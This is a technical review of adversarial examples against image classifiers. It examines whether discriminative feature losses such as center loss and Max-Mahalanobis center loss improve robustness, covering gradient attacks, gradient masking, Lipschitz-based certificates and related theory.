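# Discriminative feature learning and deep supervision as defences against adversarial examples

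## Adversarial examples, hidden features and how robustness is measured

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. In the best-studied cases, the attacker changes the pixels of an image by amounts too small to notice, and a neural network that classified the original correctly then misclassifies the altered copy, often with high confidence. One family of defences, called discriminative feature learning, changes the training objective so that the network's internal activations form tight clusters, one for each class, with wide gaps between them. Some of these defences add deep supervision, applying a training loss at intermediate layers as well as at the output.

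The significance of a reported gain in robustness depends on the attack used to measure it, so this section first describes the attacks and how they fail.

### The perturbation budget

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, define an adversarial example as an altered image $x'$ that is a small distance from the original image $x$ and that the model gives a label different from the true one. The maximum distance allowed is called the perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$. In most image work, it limits the change to each pixel value (the $\ell_\infty$ norm).

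Researchers usually test robustness on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, with an attack budget of 8/255. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change each colour value by at most 8. Papers also write this budget as 0.031 or 8. According to *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021), this is the most commonly reported task on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models.

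Real attackers need not respect such a limit. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that the setting is highly limited, but argue that a model that fails in it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. They also note that at a budget of 0.2 most CIFAR-10 images become unrecognisable, and at 0.5 an attacker can turn any image into a uniform grey square.

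*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a single linear unit to show that a change of 8 levels can be enough because many small changes in the same direction add up. If the unit has weight vector $w$, a perturbation $\eta$ shifts its output by $w^\top \eta$. If no input may change by more than $\epsilon$, the worst perturbation is $\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, which shifts the output by $\epsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ is the average size of a weight. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so at 8/255 the output can shift by about 96 times the average size of a weight, although no value moves by more than about 3% of its range.

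### From pixels to probabilities

A classifier passes an image through a sequence of layers, and each layer computes a vector of activations. These vectors are the features. The last layer turns the final feature vector $f$ into one score per class, the logits, by taking a dot product with a weight vector for each class and adding a constant:

$$z_j = w_j^\top f + b_j$$

The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

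$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class $y$:

$$L(x, y) = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

Suppose there are three classes, the first is correct, and the logits are 5, 2 and 1. The correct class gets a probability of about 0.94, and the loss is 0.07. If a perturbation moves the features so that the logits become 3, 4 and 1, the probability of the correct class drops to 0.26, the loss rises to 1.35 and the predicted label changes to the second class.

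Pixels affect the label only through the features $f$, so an attacker has to push $f$ to a point where another class has the largest logit. Cross-entropy rewards a large dot product between the features and the correct class's weight vector, but it does nothing explicit to keep such points far away. Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks* that it imposes no margin between the regions of different classes.

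### Attacks that follow the gradient

Training lowers the loss by adjusting the weights. Most attacks run the same machinery the other way: they hold the weights fixed and adjust the input so that the loss goes up. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the simplest version, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y))$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction of change that raises the loss for each pixel value. FGSM moves every value by the full budget in that direction. This is exactly the worst perturbation for a two-class linear model, but only an approximation for a deep network, because the gradient changes as the input changes. FGSM still produced an error rate of 87% on a CIFAR-10 network in 2014, at a budget of 0.1.

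Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step with a smaller step size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\right)$$

Here $\Pi$ is the projection, which after each step clips any pixel value outside the budget to the edge of the permitted range. The attack usually starts from a random point within the budget, and an attacker can restart it many times. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on individual images and found that the final loss values lay close together, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better. Croce and Hein (2020) cast some doubt on this conjecture in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble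 of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, which traced serious overestimates of robustness to PGD's fixed step size and its use of the cross-entropy loss.

FGSM and PGD both need the gradient, and therefore access to the model. A white-box attacker knows the architecture, the weights and the defence. A black-box attacker does not know the weights, and has to query the model or build adversarial examples on a substitute network. These examples often transfer to the target model. Carlini and colleagues argue for assuming white-box access by default, following a long-standing rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the adversary knows how it works.

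### Adversarial training

The most direct defence is to train on the attacks themselves. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a min-max problem over the network's weights $\theta$:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(x + \delta, y; \theta)\right]$$

In practice, the trainer handles the inner maximisation by attacking each batch of images with PGD, using the current weights. It then updates those weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images, which is the outer minimisation. The attack on the next batch uses the updated weights.

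The strength of the inner attack matters a good deal. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on a mixture of clean and FGSM images, which cut its error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues found that at larger budgets, a network trained only against FGSM overfits to the narrow set of examples FGSM generates and has no robustness against PGD. They trained their own CIFAR-10 network against seven-step PGD.

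Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, the share of unmodified test images that a model classifies correctly. For Mądry and colleagues' wide network, it was 95.2% under ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. Bunzel (2026) found that a similar gap persists. In *VanillaBench*, 98 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench averaged 87.49% clean accuracy, about 7.6 points below ordinary models of the same or a closely related architecture. Their average robust accuracy at 8/255 was 53.44%. The top entry on RobustBench in April 2026 reached 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy, using 300 million extra synthetic training images. A defence that separates features has to compare well with these adversarially trained models as well as with an undefended network.

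### Why robust accuracy is an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a given attack. A model is truly robust on an input only if no perturbation within the budget changes the label, and for a network of any size nobody can check every perturbation. An attack tries only a few. If it succeeds, the model is not robust on that image, but if it fails, a better attack may still succeed. Measured robust accuracy can therefore overestimate true robustness but never underestimate it.

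Mądry and colleagues' results for one adversarially trained network, at a perturbation budget of 8/255, show how much its measured robustness depends on the attack.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 87.3% |
| FGSM, white-box | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps, white-box | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps, white-box | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps, transferred from an independently trained copy | 64.2% |
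| PGD, 7 steps, transferred from an ordinarily trained copy | 86.0% |

This model's true robust accuracy is at most 45.8%, but someone who tested it only with adversarial examples transferred from an ordinary network would have concluded that it loses almost no accuracy under attack.

Better evaluation tools can still overestimate robustness. MeanSparse, a modification meant to improve the leading RobustBench model, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks with fixed settings. A version of PGD better suited to MeanSparse's unusual activation function lowered the score to 73.10%, below that of the original model.

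### Gradient masking

A two-point correction is small. Much larger corrections tend to come from gradient masking, in which the defence makes adversarial examples harder to find without removing them, because the model's gradients misdirect or stall the attack.

Croce and Hein point out that multiplying all of a network's logits by a large constant leaves every prediction unchanged, so the network is exactly as vulnerable as before. But the probability of the correct class becomes so close to one that the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero in ordinary computer arithmetic, and PGD has no gradient to follow. They took a published CIFAR-10 defence whose gradients had vanished in almost every coordinate, divided its logits by a constant, and got a much lower and more accurate estimate of its robustness from the same attack. Losses that act on features can cause the same problem, because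 logits are dot products with the features, and training that stretches the features out can enlarge the logits as a side effect.

Masking was widespread when researchers first looked for it. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the 2018 edition of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven depended on it. They broke six of those seven completely and the other partially. The two defences they did not break were both forms of adversarial training.

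Several signs give masking away, and each is a violation of something that ought to hold:

- Black-box attacks beat white-box ones. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so this should not happen unless the gradients are misleading.
- Accuracy stays above zero at huge budgets. With no limit on the changes, an attacker can simply replace the image with one from another class.
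- One step of FGSM does more damage than many steps of PGD, or random sampling finds adversarial examples that PGD missed.

A related warning sign is accuracy that keeps falling as the attacker adds steps. This shows that the attack is unfinished, not necessarily that the gradient is masked, but in both cases the reported accuracy overstates robustness. Carlini and colleagues advise doubling the number of steps and checking that the result doesn't change. They write that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 generally converge in under 100 or 1,000 steps.

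Thermometer encoding, one of the seven masked defences, shows the first sign clearly. It replaces each pixel value with a string of zeros and ones, which breaks the gradient. Combined with adversarial training, it had a reported accuracy of 80% against a white-box attack at 0.031, but only 67% against transferred examples in its developers' own tests. When Athalye and colleagues replaced the encoding with a smooth approximation to compute gradients, accuracy fell to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves alone.

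Developers still overlook such signs. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, a 2024 re-examination of the Sabre defence, notes that Sabre's original evaluation gave higher accuracy under 100 steps of PGD than under a single step of FGSM. The absence of such signs is also weak evidence that a defence works. Carlini and colleagues warn that there are probably completely ineffective defences that would pass every item on their checklist.

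### Adaptive attacks

Researchers give the most weight to adaptive attacks when measuring robustness. Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence has been completely specified, using knowledge of that defence and restricted only by the threat model (the stated budget and level of access). Running PGD with default settings does not qualify, even with full access to the weights. The attacker has to consider why the standard attack might fail on this model and change the loss, the optimiser or the starting point to address that.

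Developers who test a defence with an adaptive attack may still use a weak one. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen published defences, although the developers of nearly all of them had tried adaptive attacks. One technique they recommend targets hidden features directly. The attacker picks an image from another class and perturbs the input until its features at some inner layer match those of the chosen image. This is an obvious attack to try against a defence based on the claim that the features of different classes lie far apart.

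Mustafa and colleagues claim that ordinary training leaves the classes close together in feature space, where a small perturbation can move an input from one class to another. They therefore expect training that pushes the classes apart to make attacks harder.

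## When separated features guarantee robustness, and when they do not

Mustafa and colleagues support this expectation with two propositions about the feature vectors that an attacker can reach. For an image $x$, a budget $\epsilon$ and a layer that computes features $f(x)$, the reachable region is

$$P_\epsilon(x) = \{\, f(x+\delta) : \|\delta\| \le \epsilon \,\}$$

They call this region the adversarial polytope, although it need not be convex.

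### The overlap and margin propositions

The first proposition concerns overlap, the volume shared by the reachable regions of two images from different classes. According to Mustafa and colleagues, reducing this overlap lowers the attacker's success rate. In the second proposition, $\lambda$ is the largest distance from the centre of a region to the edge of a convex shape that encloses it. If the two closest samples of different classes stay more than $2\lambda$ apart, the classifier is guaranteed to be robust within the budget.

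If the regions of two images from different classes share a feature vector, at least one of the images has an adversarial example, because the classifier can give that vector only one label. But separating the regions does not guarantee robustness, because an attack succeeds once the features cross the decision boundary, which can happen before they reach another image's region. Suppose the features are single numbers, with a cat image at 0, a dog image at 10, and the boundary at 5. If an attacker can move the cat's feature by up to 6 and the dog's by up to 2, the regions run from −6 to 6 and from 8 to 12. These regions do not overlap, but the attacker can still move the cat's feature past 5, where the classifier labels it a dog.

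The margin proposition excludes this case, since $\lambda = 6$ would require the images to be more than 12 apart. When its condition holds and each region is centred on the clean features, every reachable vector lies closer to its own starting point than to any sample of another class. A classifier that assigns the class of the nearest sample would then be safe. Real classifiers compare features with a weight vector or a prototype (a vector that represents the whole class), so the distance between an image and its prototype also matters.

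### The radius depends on the network

The harder problem is $\lambda$, which measures how far the features move when the pixels change by $\epsilon$. This depends on how the network behaves around each image, but a loss computed on unmodified images constrains the features only at those images.

Suppose a network has one input and one feature. Input 0 belongs to class A, whose prototype is 0, and input 1 belongs to class B, whose prototype is 10. The feature rises linearly from 0 to 10 as the input goes from 0 to 0.01, then stays at 10. Both clean inputs map exactly to their prototypes, so no clustering loss could improve this network. Yet increasing input 0 by slightly more than 0.005 makes the network classify it as B, and with a perturbation budget of 0.031, its feature can reach any value up to B's prototype.

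*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with controlled sensitivity, makes the same point about class scores. An ordinary network may have a much larger margin at a given image than a smoother network, yet lose it after a far smaller change to the image. The tutorial concludes that a large margin is uninformative about robustness unless the network also has a known, small Lipschitz constant.

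### A guaranteed radius for nearest-prototype classifiers

The Lipschitz constant $L$ is the largest ratio of change in a function's output to change in its input. Here the relevant changes are the Euclidean distance that the features move and the largest change to any pixel value:

$$\|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\|_2 \le L\,\|\delta\|_\infty$$

Suppose a classifier assigns each image to the nearest prototype, any two prototypes are at least $D$ apart, and the features of image $x$ lie at distance $r$ from the correct one. Every wrong prototype is then at least $D - r$ away. A perturbation of size $\epsilon$ moves the features by at most $L\epsilon$, so the distance to the correct prototype is at most $r + L\epsilon$ afterwards, and the distance to any wrong one is at least $D - r - L\epsilon$. The label cannot change as long as

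$$r + L\epsilon < D - r - L\epsilon \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \epsilon < \frac{D - 2r}{2L}$$

The argument uses only the triangle inequality. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, Voráček and Hein (2022) proved the underlying result for any distance that obeys this inequality: an attacker must move a point by at least half the difference between its distances to the nearest wrong prototype and the nearest right one. Dividing this minimum distance in feature space by $L$ gives a minimum distance in pixels.

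If $D = 10$, $r = 1$ and $L = 1000$, the guaranteed radius is $(10 - 2)/2000 = 0.004$, or about one brightness level out of 255, compared with the standard budget of 0.031. The table shows how changing each quantity affects the radius.

| Case | D | r | L | Guaranteed radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.004 |
| Perfectly tight clusters | 10 | 0 | 1,000 | 0.005 |
| Prototypes twice as far apart, same L | 20 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.009 |
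| All features multiplied by ten | 100 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.004 |
| Smoother network | 10 | 1 | 127 | 0.031 |

Tightening the clusters has little effect here, because even perfectly tight clusters leave the radius at less than a sixth of the budget. $L$ would have to fall to about 127 for the radius to cover the whole budget with these prototypes. Moving the prototypes apart would help if $L$ stayed the same, but a separation loss does not constrain $L$.

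If all the features and prototypes are multiplied by ten, prototypes that were 10 apart become 100 apart, but the features also move ten times as far for the same change in the pixels. The predictions and the adversarial examples therefore stay the same, as they do when logits are rescaled. This means that a larger distance between class centres is not evidence of robustness by itself. Dividing that distance by the spread within each class removes the effect of scale, but the ratio still leaves out $L$.

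Putting the prototypes directly in pixel space avoids an unknown $L$, because no network stretches the distances. Voráček and Hein did this for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and obtained stronger guarantees against Euclidean perturbations than those published for neural networks. On CIFAR-10, however, they found that classifiers based on pixel distances were not competitive. There they compared images by LPIPS, a perceptual distance computed from the features of a fixed network, and also used LPIPS to measure the size of the attacker's perturbations. The resulting guarantee does not depend on $L$, but it covers only perturbations that are small in LPIPS, and a small change in pixel values may be large in LPIPS.

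### Guarantees from wide angles

Some methods separate classes by angle, which stops the network from gaining distance by scaling up its features. Xian, Yang and Yu (2026), in *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment*, derive a guarantee for this case. They work with datasets in which some classes have far fewer images than others, and they add a penalty that spreads the classifier's weight vectors evenly. Their Theorem 1 assumes that all features and weight vectors have length one and that the feature map has Lipschitz constant $L$. If $\theta_{\min}$ is the smallest angle between two weight vectors, the theorem states that no perturbation can change the predicted label when

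$$\epsilon < \frac{\sin(\theta_{\min}/2)}{L}$$

The theorem is false as stated. If an image's features lie just on the correct side of the boundary between two classes, a tiny perturbation can push them across, however wide the angle between the weight vectors. The proof assumes that every correctly classified image has a logit margin (the correct class's score minus the runner-up's) of at least $\sin(\theta_{\min}/2)$, but the margin near the boundary is close to zero. The last step also drops a factor of two, since the inequalities support only $\sin(\theta_{\min}/2)/(2L)$.

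The stated bound does hold for an image whose features lie exactly on the weight vector of its class. Two unit vectors at an angle $\theta$ are $2\sin(\theta/2)$ apart, and for unit vectors the largest dot product picks out the nearest one. The weight vectors therefore act as prototypes with $D = 2\sin(\theta_{\min}/2)$, and setting $r = 0$ in the nearest-prototype formula gives the bound of Xian and colleagues. For features at distance $r$ from the weight vector, the guaranteed radius shrinks to

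$$\frac{\sin(\theta_{\min}/2) - r}{L}$$

The smallest angle between any two of ten vectors is at most about 96.4 degrees, which is reached when they are equally spaced. The sine of half that angle is 0.745. With this spacing, guaranteeing robustness within a budget of 8/255 requires $L$ to be below about 24 at $r = 0$ and below about 14 at $r = 0.3$. These limits are lower than 127 because the features now have length one. Some networks approach $r = 0$ on their training images through neural collapse, in which the features of each class shrink to a point, but the features of test images may not fall at those points.

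A corollary in the same paper is sound. The guaranteed radius for an individual image is its logit margin divided by $2L$, so an image near the boundary correctly gets a small radius. Both results still need a value for $L$, and the angular penalty does not constrain the sensitivity of the feature map because it acts only on the final weight vectors.

### Measuring and controlling the Lipschitz constant

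Brau and colleagues note that every feed-forward network built from standard layers, except attention layers, has a finite Lipschitz constant. But after ordinary training its value is unknown. Multiplying the constants of the individual layers gives an upper bound with little computation. For a linear layer, the constant is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, which is the most that the matrix can stretch any vector. The resulting bound is usually far larger than the true constant. If each of 110 layers stretches distances by at most 10%, the bound is about 36,000, even if no input is stretched by every layer.

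A large $L$ does not prove that a network is vulnerable, either. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) gives the example of two points of different classes and a classifier whose output jumps at the plane midway between them. Because of the jump, the classifier has no finite Lipschitz constant, yet an attacker must move either point half the distance to the other to change its label. A steep slope does harm when it is close to the data, so the nearest-prototype guarantee needs the bound on $L$ only within the budget around each image. For a deep network, even this local constant is hard to compute exactly.

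The alternative is to build the network so that $L$ is known in advance. A Lipschitz-bounded network restricts each layer to a constant of at most one, for example by keeping its weight matrix orthogonal, and the whole network then has a constant of at most one as well. For perturbations measured by Euclidean length, Brau and colleagues give the certificate

$$\text{radius} = \frac{\text{largest score} - \text{second largest score}}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

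which takes a single pass through the network to compute. In such a network, a loss that widens the margin really does enlarge the guaranteed radius, because the network cannot pay for the margin with a larger $L$. One common choice penalises any image whose margin falls short of $\sqrt{2}L\epsilon$. Tsuzuku and colleagues had already tied the two quantities together in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018), which estimates an upper bound on $L$ during training and demands a margin in proportion to it.

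These guarantees are hard to extend to the standard budget. A change of 8/255 to all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image has a Euclidean length of about 1.74, so a Euclidean certificate must have that radius to cover every allowed perturbation. With $L = 1$, this requires a score margin of about 2.46. Attention layers, the core of transformer models, are a further difficulty because their sensitivity grows without limit as the input grows. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

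### Robust classifiers exist for separated data

No classifier can be robust if images of different classes lie too close together in pixel space. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked this for four image datasets in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* by finding, for each image, the nearest training image with a different label. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images from different classes differ by 0.212 in at least one colour value, and the closest test and training images from different classes differ by 0.220. If an attack can change each colour value by at most 0.031, two images can move at most 0.062 closer together, so no perturbed image can coincide with a perturbed image of another class. In SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the minimum was 0.094, but only after they removed three duplicate or very noisy images.

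Yang and colleagues then proved that separation of this kind makes a robust classifier possible. Suppose any two possible images of different classes are at least $2s$ apart, and let $X_i$ be the set of all possible images of class $i$. For each class, define

$$g_i(x) = \frac{1}{s}\,\mathrm{dist}(x, X_i)$$

and predict the class with the smallest value. At an image of class $y$, $g_y$ is zero and all the other values are at least 2. Each value changes by at most $1/s$ per unit of distance, so a perturbation smaller than $s$ keeps $g_y$ below 1 and the others above 1. The classifier labels every image correctly, and keeps doing so for every perturbation smaller than $s$.

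The theorem places no condition on the depth or type of network, because it constructs a function but does not show how to train one. That function measures distances to every possible image of a class, but only a sample of those images is available for training. The separation was also observed in finite datasets. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it does not establish perfect accuracy and robustness over the whole distribution, though they argue that very close pairs from different classes must be rare if none appears in the test set.

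Their measured distances between images do not rule out the Lipschitz constant of 127 required in the worked example. If the features of two images lie within 1 of prototypes that are 10 apart, the features are at least 8 apart. The closest pair of CIFAR-10 training images is 0.212 apart, so $L$ must be at least $8/0.212$, or about 38, which is well below 127.

Ordinary training makes networks far steeper than they need to be. Yang and colleagues searched within the budget around each test image for the largest ratio of change in the class scores to change in the pixels. On CIFAR-10, this ratio averaged 426 for an ordinary network, whose accuracy fell to zero under ten steps of PGD. Adversarial training lowered the average to 26, with 43.5% robust accuracy. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training with an adjustable weight on smoothness, reached 13 and 48.6% at its strongest setting. These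 figures cannot replace $L$ in the formula, because they are based on class scores rather than hidden features and the search can miss the steepest direction.

Smoothness alone did not account for the differences in robustness, because a smooth function is still easy to attack if its margins are small. Gradient regularisation, which penalises large input gradients during training, lowered the ratio to 29, almost as far as adversarial training did, but its robust accuracy was only 21.3%.

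### Why gradient descent may miss them

Training may produce a non-robust network even when a robust one exists. In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022), Vardi and colleagues proved this for two-layer networks trained on nearly orthogonal data points by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Whenever the training loss goes to zero, the network approaches a solution in which very small perturbations can flip the predicted label of every training example, although far more robust networks fit the same data.

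Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, identified what such a network learns. Their data consist of $k$ clusters in $d$ dimensions. The cluster centres $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$ are orthogonal and have length $\sqrt{d}$, and each of the two classes contains several clusters. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. After training, each hidden unit's weight vector points along the average of all the cluster centres in one class, instead of picking out a single cluster. Up to a constant factor, the network computes

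$$F(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{j \in J_+} \mu_j^\top x\Big) - \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{j \in J_-} \mu_j^\top x\Big)$$

where $J_+$ and $J_-$ are the clusters of the positive and negative class, and the sign of $F$ gives the label.

This network classifies clean data almost perfectly, but an attacker can perturb an input along every cluster centre at once. If the classes have equal numbers of clusters and we ignore the noise, an input at the centre of a positive cluster has a first term of $d$ and a second term of zero. The attacker subtracts a fraction $t$ of every positive centre and adds the same fraction of every negative centre. The first term falls to $d - tkd/2$ and the second rises to $tkd/2$, so they are equal at $t = 1/k$. Because the centres are orthogonal, this perturbation has a length of only $\sqrt{d/k}$. Half the distance between two centres is $\sqrt{d/2}$, which is larger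 by a factor of $\sqrt{k/2}$. With 10 clusters in 3,072 dimensions, as in one of their synthetic experiments, the attack needs a length of about 17.5, while half the distance between centres is 39.2.

Min and Vidal had conjectured this averaging in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2024) and supported it with simulations. They also found that training with a modified activation function, pReLU, led to a different solution, and that pReLU showed promise for robustness in preliminary experiments on real data.

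Li and colleagues proved that finer labels can prevent the averaging. They trained the network to predict which cluster an input came from, then summed the cluster probabilities within each of the two original classes. Each hidden unit aligned with a single cluster, and the classifier withstood perturbations of order $\sqrt{d}$, the best possible up to a constant factor. However, they also constructed a network that predicts the clusters with almost no loss but is still vulnerable to perturbations of order $\sqrt{d/k}$, because its weights mix each cluster's centre with the centres of its whole class. Robustness therefore depends both on the labels and on which well-fitting solution gradient descent reaches.

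These theorems assume a setting very different from a modern image classifier. The network has two layers, only the first is trained, and the starting weights are tiny. The number of dimensions must also grow at least as fast as $k^{10}$, so ten clusters would require ten billion dimensions, ignoring constant factors. Li and colleagues chose these conditions to make the calculation manageable and say they may not be the tightest possible.

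They also looked for this effect in deeper networks. They merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five and trained an 18-layer network from scratch on either the two group labels or the original ten. The network trained on ten labels was more accurate under PGD on the two-group task at the perturbation sizes they tested, and a similar experiment on MNIST gave the same result. They used only PGD, so these accuracies are upper bounds on robust accuracy. The ten-label network is also an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, a kind that had no robust accuracy in the tests by Yang and colleagues, so the improvement from finer labels is relative to a very weak baseline.

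The theory of averaging gives at best mixed support to losses that cluster features. It favours networks that keep distinct kinds of image apart, including kinds that share a label. A loss with one prototype per class has no labels for these kinds, and it pulls all the images of a class towards the same point, even when they look different.

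## Losses on the final features: what their developers found

Center loss, the earliest of these one-prototype losses, was introduced for face recognition in *A Discriminative Feature Learning Approach for Deep Face Recognition* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2016). Wen and colleagues wanted a network that could compare the faces of people absent from its training data. The network has no output class for these people, so the system has to compare feature vectors directly. This works only if two photographs of the same person give similar features, which cross-entropy does not ensure. Wen and colleagues showed this by training a digit classifier with only two features in its last hidden layer and plotting those features. A linear classifier could separate the digits, but each digit's features were widely spread.

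### Center loss

Center loss penalises this spread. Each class $j$ has a centre $c_j$, and the loss adds up the squared distances between the features $f_i$ of the images in a training batch and the centres of their classes:

$$L_C = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \|f_i - c_{y_i}\|_2^2$$

The gradient with respect to $f_i$ is $f_i - c_{y_i}$, so the pull towards the centre grows with the distance.

Ideally, each centre would be the average of all the features in its class, but recomputing that average over the whole training set after every step would take too long. Wen and colleagues therefore update the centres from the current batch. If the batch contains $n_j$ images of class $j$, the update is

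$$c_j \leftarrow c_j - \alpha\,\frac{\sum_{i:\,y_i=j}(c_j - f_i)}{1 + n_j}$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, limits the damage that a few mislabelled images can do. Suppose a centre is at 2, the batch has two images of its class with features 4 and 6, and $\alpha = 0.5$. The fraction is $(-2-4)/3 = -2$, so the centre moves to 3. A class with no images in the batch keeps its centre.

Used alone, center loss has a useless solution: the network maps every image to zero, all the centres drift to zero, and the loss vanishes. Wen and colleagues therefore added it to cross-entropy, which keeps the classes apart:

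$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda L_C$$

With $\lambda = 0.003$, their network's accuracy at judging whether two photographs show the same person rose from 97.37% to 99.28% on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard test set. The test used ordinary photographs and no adversarial examples.

Agarwal, Nguyen and Schonfeld (2018), in *Improving Robustness to Adversarial Examples by Encouraging Discriminative Features*, used the same joint loss as a defence, with $\lambda = 1$. They hypothesized that the variation of features within and between classes is one of the reasons adversarial examples exist. They tested five trained models with FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. But they gave no budget or number of steps for their CIFAR attacks, so their accuracies cannot be compared with results at 8/255. Against an attack that changes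 a single pixel, center loss improved accuracy little or not at all, and in some cases reduced it.

The idea that compact, well-separated features improve robustness still spread quickly. In 2019, *A Useful Taxonomy for Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* already proposed it as a general factor behind several published defences. The paper also noted a tension, since researchers had designed center loss and similar losses to raise ordinary accuracy, while other work suggested that improving robustness reduces accuracy.

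A clearer test of center loss comes from *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2019), which proposed a replacement for it. The researchers trained a 32-layer network on CIFAR-10 with several losses and attacked each version at 8/255. Under ten steps of untargeted PGD, which accepts any wrong label, the center-loss network kept 4.4% accuracy and the cross-entropy network 3.7%. Under targeted PGD, which pushes the image towards one chosen wrong label, both kept 1% or less. The center-loss network's small advantage under untargeted PGD therefore reflects images that the attack failed to break, and neither network shows any sign of real robustness.

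Pang and colleagues see the moving class centres as the problem with center loss. Because the centres follow the features, center loss has to be used with cross-entropy, and training has to balance how tight the clusters are against how far apart they are.

### Fixed centres at equal angles

Their replacement, the Max-Mahalanobis center (MMC) loss, fixes the centres before training. They all have the same length, and their directions make the smallest angle between any two as large as possible. For $K$ classes and at least $K-1$ features, this means that every pair of unit-length centres has the same dot product, $-1/(K-1)$.

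The construction sets one coordinate at a time. With three classes, the dot product of any two centres must be $-1/2$. The first centre is $(1, 0)$, so the second must have $-1/2$ as its first coordinate. Its length must be one, so its second coordinate is $\sqrt{3}/2 \approx 0.866$. The third centre also has $-1/2$ as its first coordinate. If its second coordinate is $b$, its dot product with the second centre is $1/4 + 0.866b$, which equals $-1/2$ when $b = -0.866$.

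Pang and colleagues then multiply the centres by a constant, 10 in their main experiments, which gives

$$\mu_1 = (10,\ 0), \qquad \mu_2 = (-5,\ 8.66), \qquad \mu_3 = (-5,\ -8.66)$$

These are the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of about 17.3. Four classes would give a regular tetrahedron. With ten classes, the angle between any two centres is 96.4 degrees and the distance is about 14.9.

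The loss is the squared distance to the centre of the correct class, with no cross-entropy term:

$$L_{\text{MMC}} = \frac{1}{2}\|f - \mu_y\|_2^2$$

The network can no longer cheat by mapping everything to zero, because zero is at distance 10 from every centre.

To classify an image, the network takes the dot product of its features with each centre and applies the softmax function. Since all the centres are equally long, the nearest centre gives the largest dot product. In the three-class example, an image with features $(6, 3)$ has scores of 60, −4 and −56, so the network assigns it to the first class. If that is the correct class, the loss is $(4^2 + 3^2)/2 = 12.5$.

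### The density argument

Pang and colleagues justify the squared distance with an argument about training data. Schmidt and colleagues had shown in 2018 that learning a robust classifier can require many more examples than learning an ordinary one. A loss can pack the features of existing images closer together, and Pang and colleagues expect that a densely packed region will contain enough examples for the network to learn robust predictions there.

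They define the sample density at a feature vector as the number of training features in a small region around it, divided by the volume of that region. Under the MMC loss, the features with loss $C$ lie on a sphere of radius $\sqrt{2C}$ around their centre. For a class with $N_y$ training images and $d$ features, Pang and colleagues derive

$$\text{density} \propto \frac{N_y\, p_y(C)}{C^{(d-1)/2}}$$

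where $p_y(C)$ describes how often the loss takes a value near $C$ in that class. The exponent is slightly wrong, because the derivation multiplies the surface of the sphere by the change in loss when it should use the change in radius. The correct exponent is $(d-2)/2$, which leaves the conclusion intact: density rises steeply near the centre. Halving the distance divides $C$ by four, so with ten features and the same $p_y(C)$, the density is 256 times as high.

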